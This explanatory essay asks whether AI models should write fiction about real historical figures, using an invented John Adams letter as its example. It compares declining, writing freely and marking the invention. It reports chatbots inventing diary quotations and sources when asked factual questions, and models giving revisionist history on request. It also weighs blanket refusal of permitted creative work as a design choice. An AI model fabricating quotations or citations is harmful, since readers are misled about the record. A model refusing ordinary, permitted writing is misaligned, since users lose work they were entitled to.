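# Writing fiction about real historical figures without contaminating the factual record

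## What fiction invents about real people, and how the inventions spread

Fiction about real historical figures gives them thoughts, words and deeds that nobody recorded. Novelists, playwrights and screenwriters have long written it, and people now also ask AI models for historical novels, film scripts, imagined letters and speculative lives. Historians, teachers, journalists and curious readers depend on a factual record, meaning the documents, scholarship, reference works and datasets they consult to learn what happened. Any trouble comes later, through leakage, which is when an invented detail passes from a work of fiction into sources that people read as fact.

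When a user asks for fiction about a real historical figure, some people think a model should decline, some think it should write as freely as a novelist does, and others think it should write the piece and mark what it made up. The right choice depends largely on what the model invents and where the text ends up.

### What each genre may invent

Historical fiction is set in the past and mixes documented people and events with invented ones. Its writers may invent nearly anything, including characters, conversations and whole episodes. A docudrama is a scripted film or series in which actors re-enact real events with at least some invented dialogue. Its makers usually keep to the known course of events and invent smaller details, especially what people said in unrecorded conversations.

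Speculative biography claims less licence than either. Brien (2015), in *The facts formed a line of buoys in the sea*, describes biographers who start from the same sources as any historian and then openly add conjecture, intuition and even guesswork, mostly about feelings and motives. Brien distinguishes this from the "based on a true story" life, which adds events and characters to make a better tale and belongs with historical fiction. The historian Natalie Zemon Davis wrote a speculative life of a sixteenth-century Moroccan diplomat who left few traces. Davis reconstructed what he was likely to have seen, heard and read, and used "would have", "may have" and "perhaps" so that readers could tell where the evidence stopped. Critics still objected to Davis's approach. Robert Finlay doubted that the characters in Davis's earlier book, *The Return of Martin Guerre*, about an impostor who lived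 for some years with a missing man's wife, had anything to do with the actual story. Readers expect a biography to be a non-fiction account, an expectation that Chappell (2025), in *Where Biography Meets Fictionality*, calls a "truth contract", but they don't expect this of a novel.

*Fictional vs. Factual Narration*, a survey of narrative theory, reviews several ways of telling fiction from factual narrative and finds most of them inadequate. References to real people don't distinguish the two, since historical novels are full of true statements about Napoleon, and neither does grammar, since a factual text can borrow a novelist's techniques. The survey favours a definition based on use, in which a narrative is factual if it is presented as true and fictional if it is not. The same words can therefore be fiction for one reader and history for another, and the difference often depends on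 signals outside the text, such as a title page.

### A letter from John Adams

Suppose a user asks a model for a scene set on the night of 2 July 1776. The Continental Congress in Philadelphia voted that day for independence from Britain. In the scene, John Adams, a Massachusetts delegate and later the second US president, writes to his wife Abigail, and the user wants the full text of the letter.

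John Adams wrote to Abigail twice on 3 July 1776, once in the morning and once in the evening, and both letters survive. In the first, he reported that "Yesterday the greatest Question was decided" (*John Adams to Abigail Adams, 3 July 1776*). In the second, he predicted that Americans would celebrate 2 July as their great anniversary, with "Guns, Bells, Bonfires and Illuminations". An invented letter to her about the independence vote, dated the night before, would seem to belong with these two.

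Small oddities would not show that an Adams letter was invented, because the genuine letters have them too. Adams had no text of the independence resolution at hand, and his version differs markedly from the one in Congress's journal. His draft of the morning letter includes a sentence worrying about the people's taste for corruption. He left it out of the copy he sent, apparently in haste, and the printed versions omitted it for generations. Anyone checking a doubtful Adams letter against an old printing would have to allow for discrepancies in the genuine letters.

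### Five kinds of invention

The musical *1776*, which opened on Broadway in 1969 and became a film in 1972, covers these same weeks. Its writers, Sherman Edwards and Peter Stone, sorted their departures from history into things altered, surmised, added, deleted and rearranged. Those headings describe what a writer does to the past, but how easily an invention passes for evidence matters more for the factual record. The inventions below are ordered from least to most likely to pass for evidence. The order is a judgement, and a good line of dialogue may well pass more easily than a clumsy letter.

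Invented private thoughts are the hardest inventions to pass off as fact. If the scene has Adams fearing, as he trims the candle, that he has ruined his children, a reader can ask how anybody would know. *Fictional vs. Factual Narration* reports that some theorists treated this inside view of another person's mind as the grammatical feature that marks the modern novel. It is now a weaker sign of fiction because biographers also write this way.

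Dialogue spreads more easily. An invented quotation, meaning words given to a real person who is not known to have said or written them, is short and carries a famous name. It may also be partly genuine. Harvard's *Presenting the Facts*, which compares *1776* with the sources, traces one of the musical's best speeches, a complaint that history will give Benjamin Franklin all the credit, to a letter that Adams wrote in 1790. The musical sets the complaint fourteen years earlier and adds a horse to it. Elsewhere, its Adams sings phrases from the evening letter of 3 July almost word for word. Someone who finds one of those phrases in the archive may reasonably but wrongly trust an invented line next to it. The script is the only source for one quip about useless men and Congress, but *Did John Adams Say, ‘One Useless Man Is A Shame’* (Sylvester, 2019) found that it circulates as the real Adams's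 own.

Composite characters and moved dates are harder to notice because they are made from real people and events. The Adams of *1776* is at times a blend of John and his cousin Samuel. The play also has Congress debate the Declaration before voting for independence, though the debate came after the vote, and it puts the signing on 4 July, though most delegates signed on 2 August. Edwards explained that the true order would have used up the audience's interest too early. Viewers come away with a wrong account of who did what and when, even though no single line sounds invented.

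An invented document goes further, because historians use letters and diary entries as evidence. The Adams letter in the scene has a place, a date, a salutation and a signature. It makes sense without the rest of the scene, so a reader can copy the whole letter out of the story.

The last of the five kinds of invention is the invented source reference. The Adams Family Catalog, an index to the family's papers, lists one of the genuine letters with its date, place, opening words and page numbers in two nineteenth-century editions. A model can produce a reference in the same format for a letter that never existed. Many readers assume that somebody has already checked a cited source, so they don't check it themselves. An invented reference is also the easiest of the five to refute, provided that someone looks in the cited volume.

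### Fiction and hallucination

A model can also invent an Adams letter when nobody has asked for fiction. If a student asks what Adams wrote home after the vote, the model may answer with a fluent paragraph that Adams never wrote, and that paragraph could match the novelist's letter word for word. Fabricating false statements in an answer that is supposed to be factual is usually called hallucination.

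Hallucination and requested fiction differ in whether anyone knows the text is invented. Narrative theory separates fiction from error and from lying, although all three can consist of untrue sentences. In fiction, the people involved understand that they are pretending. People making an error have no such understanding, and a liar must know at least some of the truth in order to hide it. Hallucination is closest to error, because the student believes the paragraph and no person decided to make it up. With requested fiction, at least the user who asked for it knows it is invented and can tell others.

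The remedies therefore differ too. To avoid hallucinating, a model needs better knowledge or more readiness to admit that it has none. When a novelist asks for an invented letter, the model does nothing wrong by writing it, and the risk begins when the text reaches people who never saw the request. Both problems can occur in one conversation. If the user reads the scene and then asks which archive holds the letter, the question is factual, and a model that answers with a volume and page has moved from fiction to hallucination.

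### The route from story to record

Leakage needs no dishonesty at any point. For the Adams letter it could run like this:

1. The model writes the scene. The request stands directly above it in the chat window, and nobody is misled.
2. The user copies the letter by itself, for a slide or a class handout, and leaves the request and the rest of the scene behind.
3. Someone posts the letter online, perhaps on a page of quotations for the Fourth of July.
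4. Another writer cites that page in an article or a book. The letter now appears to have a source, and later writers can cite the article.
5. A model takes in one of these pages and repeats the letter to someone who has asked a question about history.

Most passages presumably stop at the first step. But people carried out the middle steps long before computers, and something similar happened to the genuine letters of 3 July. The *Adams Family Correspondence*, the documentary edition of the family's letters, reports that a Boston newspaper in 1805 combined extracts from the two letters and printed them as one. It dated the result 5 July and changed "Second" to "Fourth", so that Adams seemed to have foretold the holiday that Americans actually kept. Other papers and holiday speakers copied it. In 1819 Adams supplied the full texts, and the *Columbian Centinel* printed them correctly. Two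 days later another Boston paper again printed an extract under the wrong date. Organisers of the Fourth of July feasts at Faneuil Hall put the garbled version on their admission cards and sent one to Adams in 1821. By 1826 the *Centinel* too was quoting him in favour of the Fourth. The case is milder than fiction because the newspaper altered real letters rather than inventing one, but it shows that a correction may have little effect once a convenient text is circulating.

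The fifth step is the new one, and a model can take in a page in two ways. One is retrieval, in which the model looks up web pages or documents while it answers. The system runs a search and gives the model text from some of the results, which it can draw on as it writes its reply. A single page can be enough to affect the reply, and it can do so as soon as a search engine finds it. The reply often includes a link that the reader can check, and later answers can improve if the owner corrects the page.

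Training data is the text from which a language model learns. Meta (2025), defending its Llama models in a copyright suit, told the court that web crawls make up the vast majority of it. Training data also includes books, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, prepared them. The company copied selected books from a central library and removed low-value or repeated text such as headers, footers and page numbers. It then converted the rest into tokens, the number codes that stand for short runs of characters. During training, the model learns statistical relationships among trillions of tokens. The plaintiffs in the Anthropic case had written four novels and five works of non-fiction between them, and the company processed both in the same way.

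Some information about a book's origin is removed before a model is trained on it. Meta removed copyright notices and other repetitive text from the books in its training data and called this common industry practice. A filter for repetition could plausibly also remove a stock sentence such as "This is a work of fiction." Meta also experimented with adding attribution data to the training text and was unsure of the effect.

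How much of any one text survives training is in dispute. The court in the Anthropic case assumed the plaintiffs' claim that the models had memorised their books almost verbatim, while Meta maintained that no individual work's expression remains in its model. Fiction can leak into the factual record even without verbatim memorisation, because a model that cannot recite an invented letter may still have learned that Adams wrote home on the night of the vote. By then there is no link to trace the claim to its source, and correcting a page would not remove it from the model. Experiments are needed to show whether models learn such claims from text labelled as fiction.

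### What AI changes

Novelists have always been able to forge a convincing Adams letter, but it took reading, time and some talent. Most wrote one or two and put them in a book.

AI has made it faster to invent historical material, and so far this is easiest to see in pictures. In *Real Enough?*, Evill-Pearce asked an image generator for a vintage photograph of a newly discovered Egyptian tomb and had one within a minute. DIZH's *AI-generated history videos* describes clips of historical figures flooding social media after OpenAI released its video model Sora 2, including one of Stalin stealing chips from McDonald's. Nobody will cite that clip as evidence, and the tomb photograph had visible flaws, including a sphinx with three front legs. A current model can write an invented letter in seconds, and its text has no visual flaws to show that it is fake.

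Period style used to offer some protection against fakes, because careless imitators got the spelling or rhythm wrong. Language models were trained on a great deal of eighteenth-century prose and can supply the capital letters, the dashes and the appeals to Providence. In DW's *Why are "historical" AI videos so popular?* (2026), the media researcher Roland Meyer said that AI-generated images of the past are convincing because they match what people already expect of it. The same should hold for prose. To most readers, an invented Adams who foresees fireworks will sound more like Adams than the real one, who spends much of the evening letter complaining about the loss of Canada.

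A printed novel also has a cover, a title page, a publisher and a place on the fiction shelves, which together make it hard to mistake for a collection of letters. Chat output is bare text. Unless the model adds something to mark the Adams letter as fiction, the only sign is the user's request, a sentence or two further up the window that no one would think to copy along with the letter.

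## The case for declining to write real people

The most cautious response to the Adams request is to decline it. Among the big AI companies, Anthropic has the clearest written statement of this view, in the system prompts for its Claude models. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's first message in every conversation.

### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the prompt that took effect on 1 September 2026. It describes Claude as happy to write creative content about fictional characters, but says Claude "avoids writing content involving real, named public figures" and avoids persuasive content that gives such figures fictional quotes. Read literally, the first restriction covers an affectionate comic sketch as well as a forged letter. Claude can still write factual biography, because the prompt lets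 it discuss virtually any topic factually. "Avoids" is weaker than the "NEVER" in the prompt's child-safety rules, which suggests a default with some room for exceptions.

Anthropic's rule against putting fictional quotes from real public figures in persuasive content dates from early 2025. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), an archive of past versions, shows no such rule in the November 2024 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which listed creative writing and role-play among the tasks Claude was happy to help with. The prompt for Sonnet 3.7, a model from February 2025, ruled out persuasive content with fictional quotes from "real public people or offices". For Claude Opus 4, later that year, Anthropic changed the phrase to "real public figures", which no longer explicitly covers offices such as the White House. The wording has hardly changed since, and the rule is still in Anthropic's *Prompt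 sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November.

The Opus 5 prompt also instructs Claude to decline only where helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". An invented letter from Adams to his wife would rarely meet that test, and the prompt has no rule for which instruction takes priority.

It is also unclear whether Adams, who died in 1826, counts as a public figure. The Fable 5.1 prompt lets Claude reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, but it sets no such cut-off date for people. The concern with persuasive content fits living politicians best, and a reader could reasonably apply the rule only to them, though the words "real, named" fit Adams just as well.

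The prompts that contain this rule also apply only to Claude's website and mobile apps. They don't cover the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products, so a novel-writing tool that uses Claude may not have this instruction. The software developer Simon Willison has pointed out that Anthropic doesn't publish crucial portions of the full prompt, and those portions could affect how the rule works.

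Anthropic states the rule without giving reasons for it. The arguments that follow are the ones a defender could offer.

### What happens to the text afterwards

A novelist and a forger can send the same request for a letter from Adams. Their words are the model's only evidence of what they intend, and the model can't track the letter once somebody copies it.

In its Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic already applies this reasoning to weapons, treating a weapon specification as "the same artifact" whether the user calls it defensive or fictional. A defender of refusal can say the same of an invented letter, which reads the same on a quotations page whatever the user intended. But an invented letter does far less harm than a weapon design, so the comparison supports the reasoning much better than it supports an equally strict rule.

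One objection is that no writer has ever known where a text would end up. Sherman Edwards and Peter Stone could not have stopped anyone from quoting their Adams as the real one, and few people would conclude that they should have left *1776* unwritten. A model that applied the rule to the dead would refuse to help with the central characters of a centuries-old literary form. Defenders can answer that novelists can still write Adams's lines themselves and use the model for research, or ask it for an invented clerk who watches the Congress at work. Those are real options, but a novel about independence would be odd if the clerk never heard a named delegate speak.

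### Small costs and large ones

Almost any text can later be used in ways its writer did not intend, so that risk alone does not justify declining. Defenders of declining add that a refusal disappoints one user, who can do something else, while a false quotation may mislead thousands of people who never agreed to take the risk.

The case for refusing depends on how often invented letters leak into the factual record, how many people each leaked letter misleads, and why users want the letters. Suppose, for illustration, that one letter in 10,000 leaks and that each leaked letter misleads 5,000 readers. A model would then have to refuse 10,000 users, on average, to spare 5,000 people a false belief about what Adams wrote. That may be a good trade if most of those users wanted casual entertainment, but it looks worse if many were writing books.

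The calculation also depends on refused users giving up. If nine in ten get the letter from another model, the same 10,000 refusals spare only 500 people.

There is little data on how often models refuse requests for historical fiction, but a related experiment suggests that most would comply. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports how often ten models explicitly refused to write posts supporting fabricated claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 claims, or 2.4%, and Claude Opus 5 refused 3. The other eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, refused none. A fabricated claim is a clearer case for refusal than a scene in a novel, so a user refused by one model could probably find another that would write the scene easily.

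The same experiments also offer defenders some support. When the researchers later asked for recommendations, the models often recommended an entity that did not exist. The rate ranged from 15.3% for Opus 5 to 75.8% for Qwen3-32B when the models relied on evidence they already had, and it fell by only a few points when they searched again. Invented material can evidently have a lot of influence once it is in circulation, although a made-up entity in a simulated network is different from a made-up letter.

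A defender might still say that a company is responsible for what its own model writes, whatever its competitors do. That is a respectable position, but it doesn't show that declining makes the factual record any more accurate.

### People who never agreed

Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-American film star and inventor, disowned the ghostwritten autobiography published under her name in 1966. In 2024 a researcher built a chatbot that spoke as Lamarr, with that book as part of the background material. When a user asked about simulating people's voices without their consent, the bot replied that this violated their rights, though it was itself simulating Lamarr.

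Defenders of refusal argue that a person who never agreed to be portrayed can't correct the portrayal, and that first-person fiction goes further than description because it makes the person appear to speak. Their objection is strongest when the person is alive or has close family, as the dispute between Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate and OpenAI over Sora videos suggests.

Biographers don't ask permission either, and a general rule of consent would let powerful people veto honest books about themselves. Anyone who would require consent for fiction has to explain why an invented speech needs permission when a hostile biography does not. The most likely explanation is that readers may take the speech for the person's own words. But that objection is about deception, and a clear label might answer it. The consent argument adds little in the case of Adams, who has been dead for two centuries.

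### Competition with the real sources

Historians worry instead that a fluent imitation will take the place of the document it imitates. *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a small test of this. Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, teaches from the wartime diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old schoolgirl. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and Sand's translation of one entry isn't online. Sand asked three chatbots what Setsuko had written about Saipan, the Pacific island that US forces captured in 1944.

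DeepSeek answered that there were no widely known records of such a diary. ChatGPT gave several lines of false quotation. Google's Gemini made Setsuko a typist on Saipan and began her diary with a line that belongs to an unidentified Japanese soldier. When Sand asked for sources, ChatGPT and Gemini added to their stories.

During the battle, the real Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside, not on Saipan. She was going to school and working in an aircraft factory. After reading a newspaper report of civilian suicides on the island, she wrote that she hoped to be no weaker than the women who had died there. Gemini's Setsuko moves from pride to disillusionment, which is closer to what a modern reader expects of a war diary. Sand argues that chatbots flatten the past like this because they build their answers from the most popular sources. The invented diary is also easier to find than the real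 one, since anyone can ask Gemini for it.

Sand tried one question on three chatbots and is wary of drawing general conclusions from it. Because the question was factual, the answers were hallucinations, which a rule against fiction would not have prevented. The test supports the narrower point that a plausible imitation can crowd out an obscure source. Adams is much better protected because his letters are in print and online.

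The Lamarr chatbot raises the same worry about a famous person. It ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for 25 days at an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. The builder wrote 64 instructions covering Lamarr's life, inventions and speech, set the conversation in a Hollywood café in 1951, and otherwise relied on what the model had learned in training. Visitors liked the chatbot, but the builder found it polished and hollow. It gave the wrong date for the film *Ecstasy*, although the instructions contained the right one. It also avoided Lamarr's Jewish ancestry and Nazism unless a user asked precise questions about them, even though one instruction mentioned her first husband's connections to Hitler and Mussolini.

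Newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o mini did in 2024, but the builder's main objection would still apply. The bot stated its mistakes with the confidence of someone who had been there, whereas historical fiction, the builder noted, is at least openly fiction. The Lamarr case is therefore a better argument against chatbots that pose as historical figures and speak with authority about their own lives than against a scene in a novel.

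There is little evidence on how accurate such chatbots are. *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI* (2025) built a Vincent van Gogh chatbot whose memory came from his letters and a biography. The paper used only automated metrics. It showed that the bot resisted slipping into the third person but did not systematically measure its factual accuracy, and no historians, teachers or students tried it. The method needs about 500 pages of biographical material and probably works best for Western figures of the eighteenth to twentieth centuries, so Adams would easily qualify but Setsuko would not.

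*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) did measure accuracy, though about events rather than figures. It covered 500 contested events from 45 countries and paired a factual account of each with a documented revisionist one. An answer passed only if it reflected the factual account and rejected the revisionist one, so treating the two as equally valid counted as a failure. All the models gave far more revisionist accounts when users asked for them. A model imitating Adams could presumably be led in the same way to express opinions that suit the user.

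### Whether refusal would hamper teaching

Teachers can use these imitations in class. Klein (2023), in *Chatbots That Impersonate Famous Figures*, imagined James Madison telling a social studies class about drafting the US Constitution, but warned that many of the tools mixed errors with verifiable facts. Teachers could not give that lesson with a model that declined to play Madison.

Some history educators would not miss AI imitations of historical figures. Members of the Digital Inquiry Group argued in Education Week (2025) that education should teach students to grapple with complexity and that AI is designed to avoid it. The group has spent more than two decades developing lessons around historical documents. On their view, a class studying the vote for independence should read what Adams wrote. His evening letter of 3 July, in which he grumbles about Canada, would give students more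 to argue over than a tidy imitation.

Museum designers have dealt with chatbots' invented facts by presenting the conversation as fiction, which complicates the case for refusal. In an early pilot, *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material* (2025) found invented facts very hard to remove without also deadening the conversation, and suggested inviting visitors to treat the chatbot's words as fictional role-play. *If These Walls Could Talk* (2026) reports a trial of that idea at the Workers Museum in Denmark. The designers gave a chatbot *Pelle the Conqueror*, Martin Andersen Nexø's novel about the workers' struggle, and had it answer as the main character. Keeping Pelle in character proved easier than keeping a lively chatbot truthful. If Pelle, a poor nineteenth-century worker, said he loved sushi, that would also matter less than the same mistake in the museum's voice.

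The designers describe the trial as promising but give no measurements. If they are right, open fiction may be safer than a simulation that claims to be factual, which counts against a blanket refusal. But Pelle is an invented worker in a real strike, and Anthropic's rule allows a chatbot to play such a character. The trial doesn't show that a chatbot playing Adams would be equally harmless, because visitors can't mistake an invented worker's lines for a famous man's actual words.

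### What happens to the Adams letter

A model that follows this view does not write the letter of 2 July. It can describe what happened in Congress that day and quote accurately from the two genuine letters of 3 July. It can also offer a letter from an invented witness, perhaps a lodger in the same boarding house who heard the delegates come home.

For a student who wanted to know what Adams thought, that is better than what they asked for. For the novelist it is a poor substitute, because the scene is about Adams and the surviving letters were written the next day. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behaviour, is more permissive, so the novelist can ask an OpenAI model instead. The letter may then exist anyway, and the model that declined can't attach a note saying that Adams never wrote it.

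## The case for writing freely

People who think a model should simply write the Adams letter usually start by arguing that the letter wouldn't be a lie. Lying means asserting something false and wanting others to believe it, and a novelist who invents a letter asserts nothing about what Adams did on the night of 2 July 1776, however convincing the letter is. On this view, a model that writes the letter is doing a novelist's ordinary work, and should write it well and without a warning.

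### Fiction as pretended assertion

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), the American philosopher John Searle developed this argument by comparing a New York Times report with the opening of *The Red and the Green*, Iris Murdoch's novel set in Dublin in 1916. The reporter makes assertions, so she commits herself to the truth of what she writes, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and must believe it. If she falls short, readers can call her mistaken, careless or dishonest. Murdoch's sentences about a lieutenant pottering in a garden are just as literal, but she takes on none of these obligations.

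Searle argues that Murdoch pretends to assert, and that pretending need not deceive. Someone who pretends to be Richard Nixon to get past the Secret Service is deceiving people, but someone who does so in a game of charades is not. Fiction is like the charades because its conventions suspend the usual obligations of assertion. A person who didn't understand those conventions would think fiction was lying.

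On this account the author's intention, not the wording, makes a text fiction. When a model writes the letter, the intention presumably comes from the user who asked for it. In a first-person story, the author also pretends to be the narrator. Arthur Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr Watson making assertions about Sherlock Holmes, and whoever writes the Adams letter pretends to be Adams telling Abigail about the vote. Unlike Watson, Adams existed and left real letters, which people could confuse with this one.

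Searle treats only part of a novel as pretence. The Napoleon of *War and Peace* is the real Napoleon, though Pierre and Natasha are invented. Searle works out what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle has made a mistake if Holmes and Watson go from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, but not merely because Watson never existed.

By that test, a realistic novel makes a mistake if it puts Adams in Boston on the night of the vote, but not if it has him trim a candle. The letter is harder to classify. Most readers of historical fiction would accept it as invention, but a reader who knows the family's papers might call it an error, because what Adams wrote and when is part of what historians know about him. So it is too simple to say that fiction does not assert. A historical novel mixes real commitments with pretended ones, and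 readers can't tell from the sentences which are which. Searle observes that this mixture lets readers treat a realistic story as "an extension of our existing knowledge". He was explaining how such fiction works, but his observation also describes how leakage might begin.

### What is true in the story

David Lewis, another American philosopher, asked in *Truth in Fiction* (1978) what makes a statement true in a story when the text never states it. For example, Holmes lives nearer to Paddington than to Waterloo, though Conan Doyle doesn't mention it. Lewis compares possible worlds, or complete ways things might have been, in which someone tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if at least one of these worlds where it holds is more like the actual world than any where it fails. The most similar worlds can keep London's actual geography, so Holmes lives nearer to Paddington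 than to Waterloo.

Lewis also gave a second version, which measures closeness to the world as the author's community generally believed it to be, instead of to the actual world. If everyone in that community thought that Congress signed the Declaration on 4 July, that could be the signing date in a novel even if the novel never mentioned the signing.

Both versions explain how readers fill in details about a real person in a story. Readers assume that the Adams of the scene is a lawyer from Massachusetts with a wife called Abigail, even if the novelist doesn't say so. These facts pass from history into the story, but nothing in Lewis's theory justifies carrying the story's inventions back. "In the story, Adams wrote home on the night of the vote" is true, but without the words "in the story" it is a claim about history that no surviving letter supports.

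Lewis noted that people often leave out words like "in the story" when they talk about fiction. This does little harm with Holmes, because most people know he is a character. But without those words, a sentence about what Adams does in a novel looks like an ordinary historical claim. Defenders of free writing can fairly answer that the error is in the shortened sentence, not in the novel.

### The novelist's defence

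Hilary Mantel, who wrote the *Wolf Hall* novels about Henry VIII's minister Thomas Cromwell, defended historical fiction in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2017. She argued that history is a way of organising what people don't know about the past, rather than the past itself. Evidence survives by accident, and much of what people thought and said was never written down. A novelist follows the same documents as a historian and then imagines people who don't yet know how their lives will turn out.

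Mantel also argued that readers who choose a novel about the Tudors are knowingly asking for one writer's interpretation, not a replica of the past. Treating them as victims of deception would be condescending.

The argument about partial evidence justifies imagination, but it doesn't make inventions harmless to the factual record, because they are hardest to refute where the record has gaps. Anyone can check a false claim about the letters of 3 July against the manuscripts, but no surviving letter from the night before would contradict an invented one. Mantel also limited what she invented. She said that she would make up a man's inner torments but not the colour of his wallpaper, because somebody might know the colour. A model that wrote as Mantel did would do a good deal of research first.

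Her point about readers is convincing for people who buy novels. It doesn't cover people who meet a paragraph from a novel somewhere else.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's rules for its models are close to this view. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to be willing to write untrue things where "a reasonable user would not expect veracity", such as in creative writing and role-play. It also told them to comply with creative requests without imposing an objective point of view, and to refuse only when a rule requires it.

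One worked example resembles the Adams letter. A user writing a satirical news article asks for made-up government statistics, and the approved reply attributes an unemployment rate of 2.3% to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI comments that this isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. The figure is invented evidence with an official source, yet the comment addresses only the person who asked for it. The general rule against lying also forbids models from misleading third parties, who arguably include anyone who later finds the statistic by itself.

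Users can change some of these rules, depending on the level of authority OpenAI gives each one. They can't override the rules at the top, but they can override "user" defaults by explicit instruction and "guidelines" even by implication. For instance, asking for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. The rule against lying is a user default. OpenAI also wants models to follow developers' requests "without trying to police the truth", though it warns that using the output to mislead others may break its usage policies. So a novelist could tell the model to leave out all notes about what it invented, and the company behind a writing app could do the same for all its customers.

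The same edition protects real people in several ways, but none of its rules would stop the Adams letter. Models must not reveal private or sensitive information about real people, and users cannot override that rule. Models also avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals by default, but a user can ask for it, as in a comic roast. OpenAI also lists among its risks the sharing of inaccurate and damaging information about a person that social media may then amplify. That is a fair description of leakage, but OpenAI lists it under errors a model makes while doing a task, not under fiction a user requested.

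OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This is relevant when a user later asks where Adams's invented letter is kept. A larger revision on 29 October organises the guidance around five values and aims at good judgement in situations that the instructions don't explicitly address, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar". He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

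Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the revised spec, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. This gives critics of free writing an argument, because a company that accepts it can't judge an invented document solely by what the user who requested it believes.

Anthropic and Google also separate fiction from deception. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, and role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. By that reasoning Claude could write the Adams letter honestly, so the company's system-prompt rule against such content must rest on some other concern. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bars impersonating anyone, "living or dead", without disclosure and in order to deceive.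 It allows exceptions for artistic and educational work, so it would fault a forger but not a novelist who asked for the same text.

### When the conventions are left behind

The conventions that separate fiction from lying work only for readers who know they apply. Someone who copies a paragraph usually leaves out the book cover or the user's request that showed it was fiction. Searle describes an understanding between author and reader about how far a story departs from fact, but a stranger who finds the paragraph on a website has no such understanding with the author.

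Readers can recognize some kinds of fiction even from a fragment. Private thoughts are one sign, and so are the stage directions and speakers' names on a page of a docudrama script. Searle compares the text of a play to a recipe because it mostly tells actors how to pretend, and few people would mistake such instructions for a historical document.

An invented letter keeps no such sign when it is copied out of a novel. The novelist pretends to report events and, within that report, pretends to be Adams writing home. Without the first pretence, the letter looks like a sincere message from Adams to his wife.

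Quotation cards, which set a famous person's words beside a portrait, are worse still. People make them to share, and the only text is usually the quotation and the name, so an invented quotation appears without the story a novel could put around it. If a user asks a model for "a John Adams quote about independence" to put on a card, it isn't clear that the user wants fiction. The case for writing freely is therefore much stronger for scenes than for letters, and it hardly applies to cards.

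### Who is to blame

Defenders reply that whoever removes the context is responsible for what follows. Searle's account supports them. The novelist only pretended to assert that Adams wrote the letter, but a person who posts it as genuine does assert this and so must have evidence for it.

OpenAI reasons similarly about shoplifting. A shopkeeper who asks which methods thieves use should get an answer, even though a thief could ask the same question. If a thief does, the company regards it as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the user's account.

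This is a good reply when somebody deceives on purpose, but leakage often has no obvious culprit. A teacher might put the letter on a slide and tell the class that it is invented, and a pupil who was away that day might copy it from the slide into an essay. Neither acted dishonestly, and closing an account would achieve little, since the pupil may never have used the model. Even when someone is clearly to blame, blaming them doesn't remove the letter from pages where it has already been copied.

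The shoplifting example also supports only part of the defenders' case. OpenAI's stated reason is that withholding all knowledge with a possible bad use would be impractical. That is a strong argument against refusing to write the letter, but not against adding a line saying that Adams never wrote it, because the novelist still gets the whole letter and can easily delete the line.

Defenders have to argue that even this line is too intrusive. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told models to avoid excessive disclaimers, partly because users may find them condescending, which gave defenders some support. The company has since dropped most of its style rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), so defenders now have to rely more on the annoyance itself. A note after every scene of a long novel would certainly annoy its author, but a single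 note under a letter that could pass for a real document is much easier to tolerate.

### Writing the letter in full

A model that follows this view writes the whole letter, dated from Philadelphia on the night of 2 July. In it, Adams tells Abigail about the vote, and the model imitates his capitalization and bad temper. It may include real phrases from the letters of 3 July if the novelist likes them. The letter ends with Adams's signature, and the model adds no note after it unless the novelist asks for one.

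The model must still be honest outside the fiction. If the user asks whether Adams really wrote the letter, the model has to say that he didn't. If the user mentions a plan to sell it as a genuine manuscript, the model should refuse, just as OpenAI wants its models to refuse a user who asks how to copy a doctor's signature for an insurance claim. Unless the user reveals such a plan, the model assumes good intentions and doesn't question the user's motives to decide whether to refuse. If the user asks for only the letter, the model writes it without adding a scene around it.

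## The case for marking what is invented, and historians' norms for doing it

A third group would have the model write the Adams letter and say beside it that Adams never wrote it. They think a writer may invent things about real people as long as readers can tell which parts are invented. Historians worked out much of this view, because they too have to write about things that nobody recorded, and they have long disagreed about how plainly a writer must mark a guess.

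### Thucydides and the composed speech

Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth century BC, filled his account of the war between Athens and Sparta with speeches for which he had no transcripts. In book 1, chapter 22, he explains that he heard some himself and learned of others from informants, and that nobody could remember the exact words. He therefore wrote what the occasion seemed to call for each speaker to say, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had actually said.

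Thucydides disclosed his method for writing speeches, and he added that he held his account of events to a stricter standard. Scholars still argue about this passage, since the speech that best suits an occasion may not be the one that anybody gave. Thucydides also marked the speeches themselves, usually by introducing them with a Greek word that means "of this kind", which is a weaker claim than exact quotation. English translators often lose this distinction by writing "as follows" instead.

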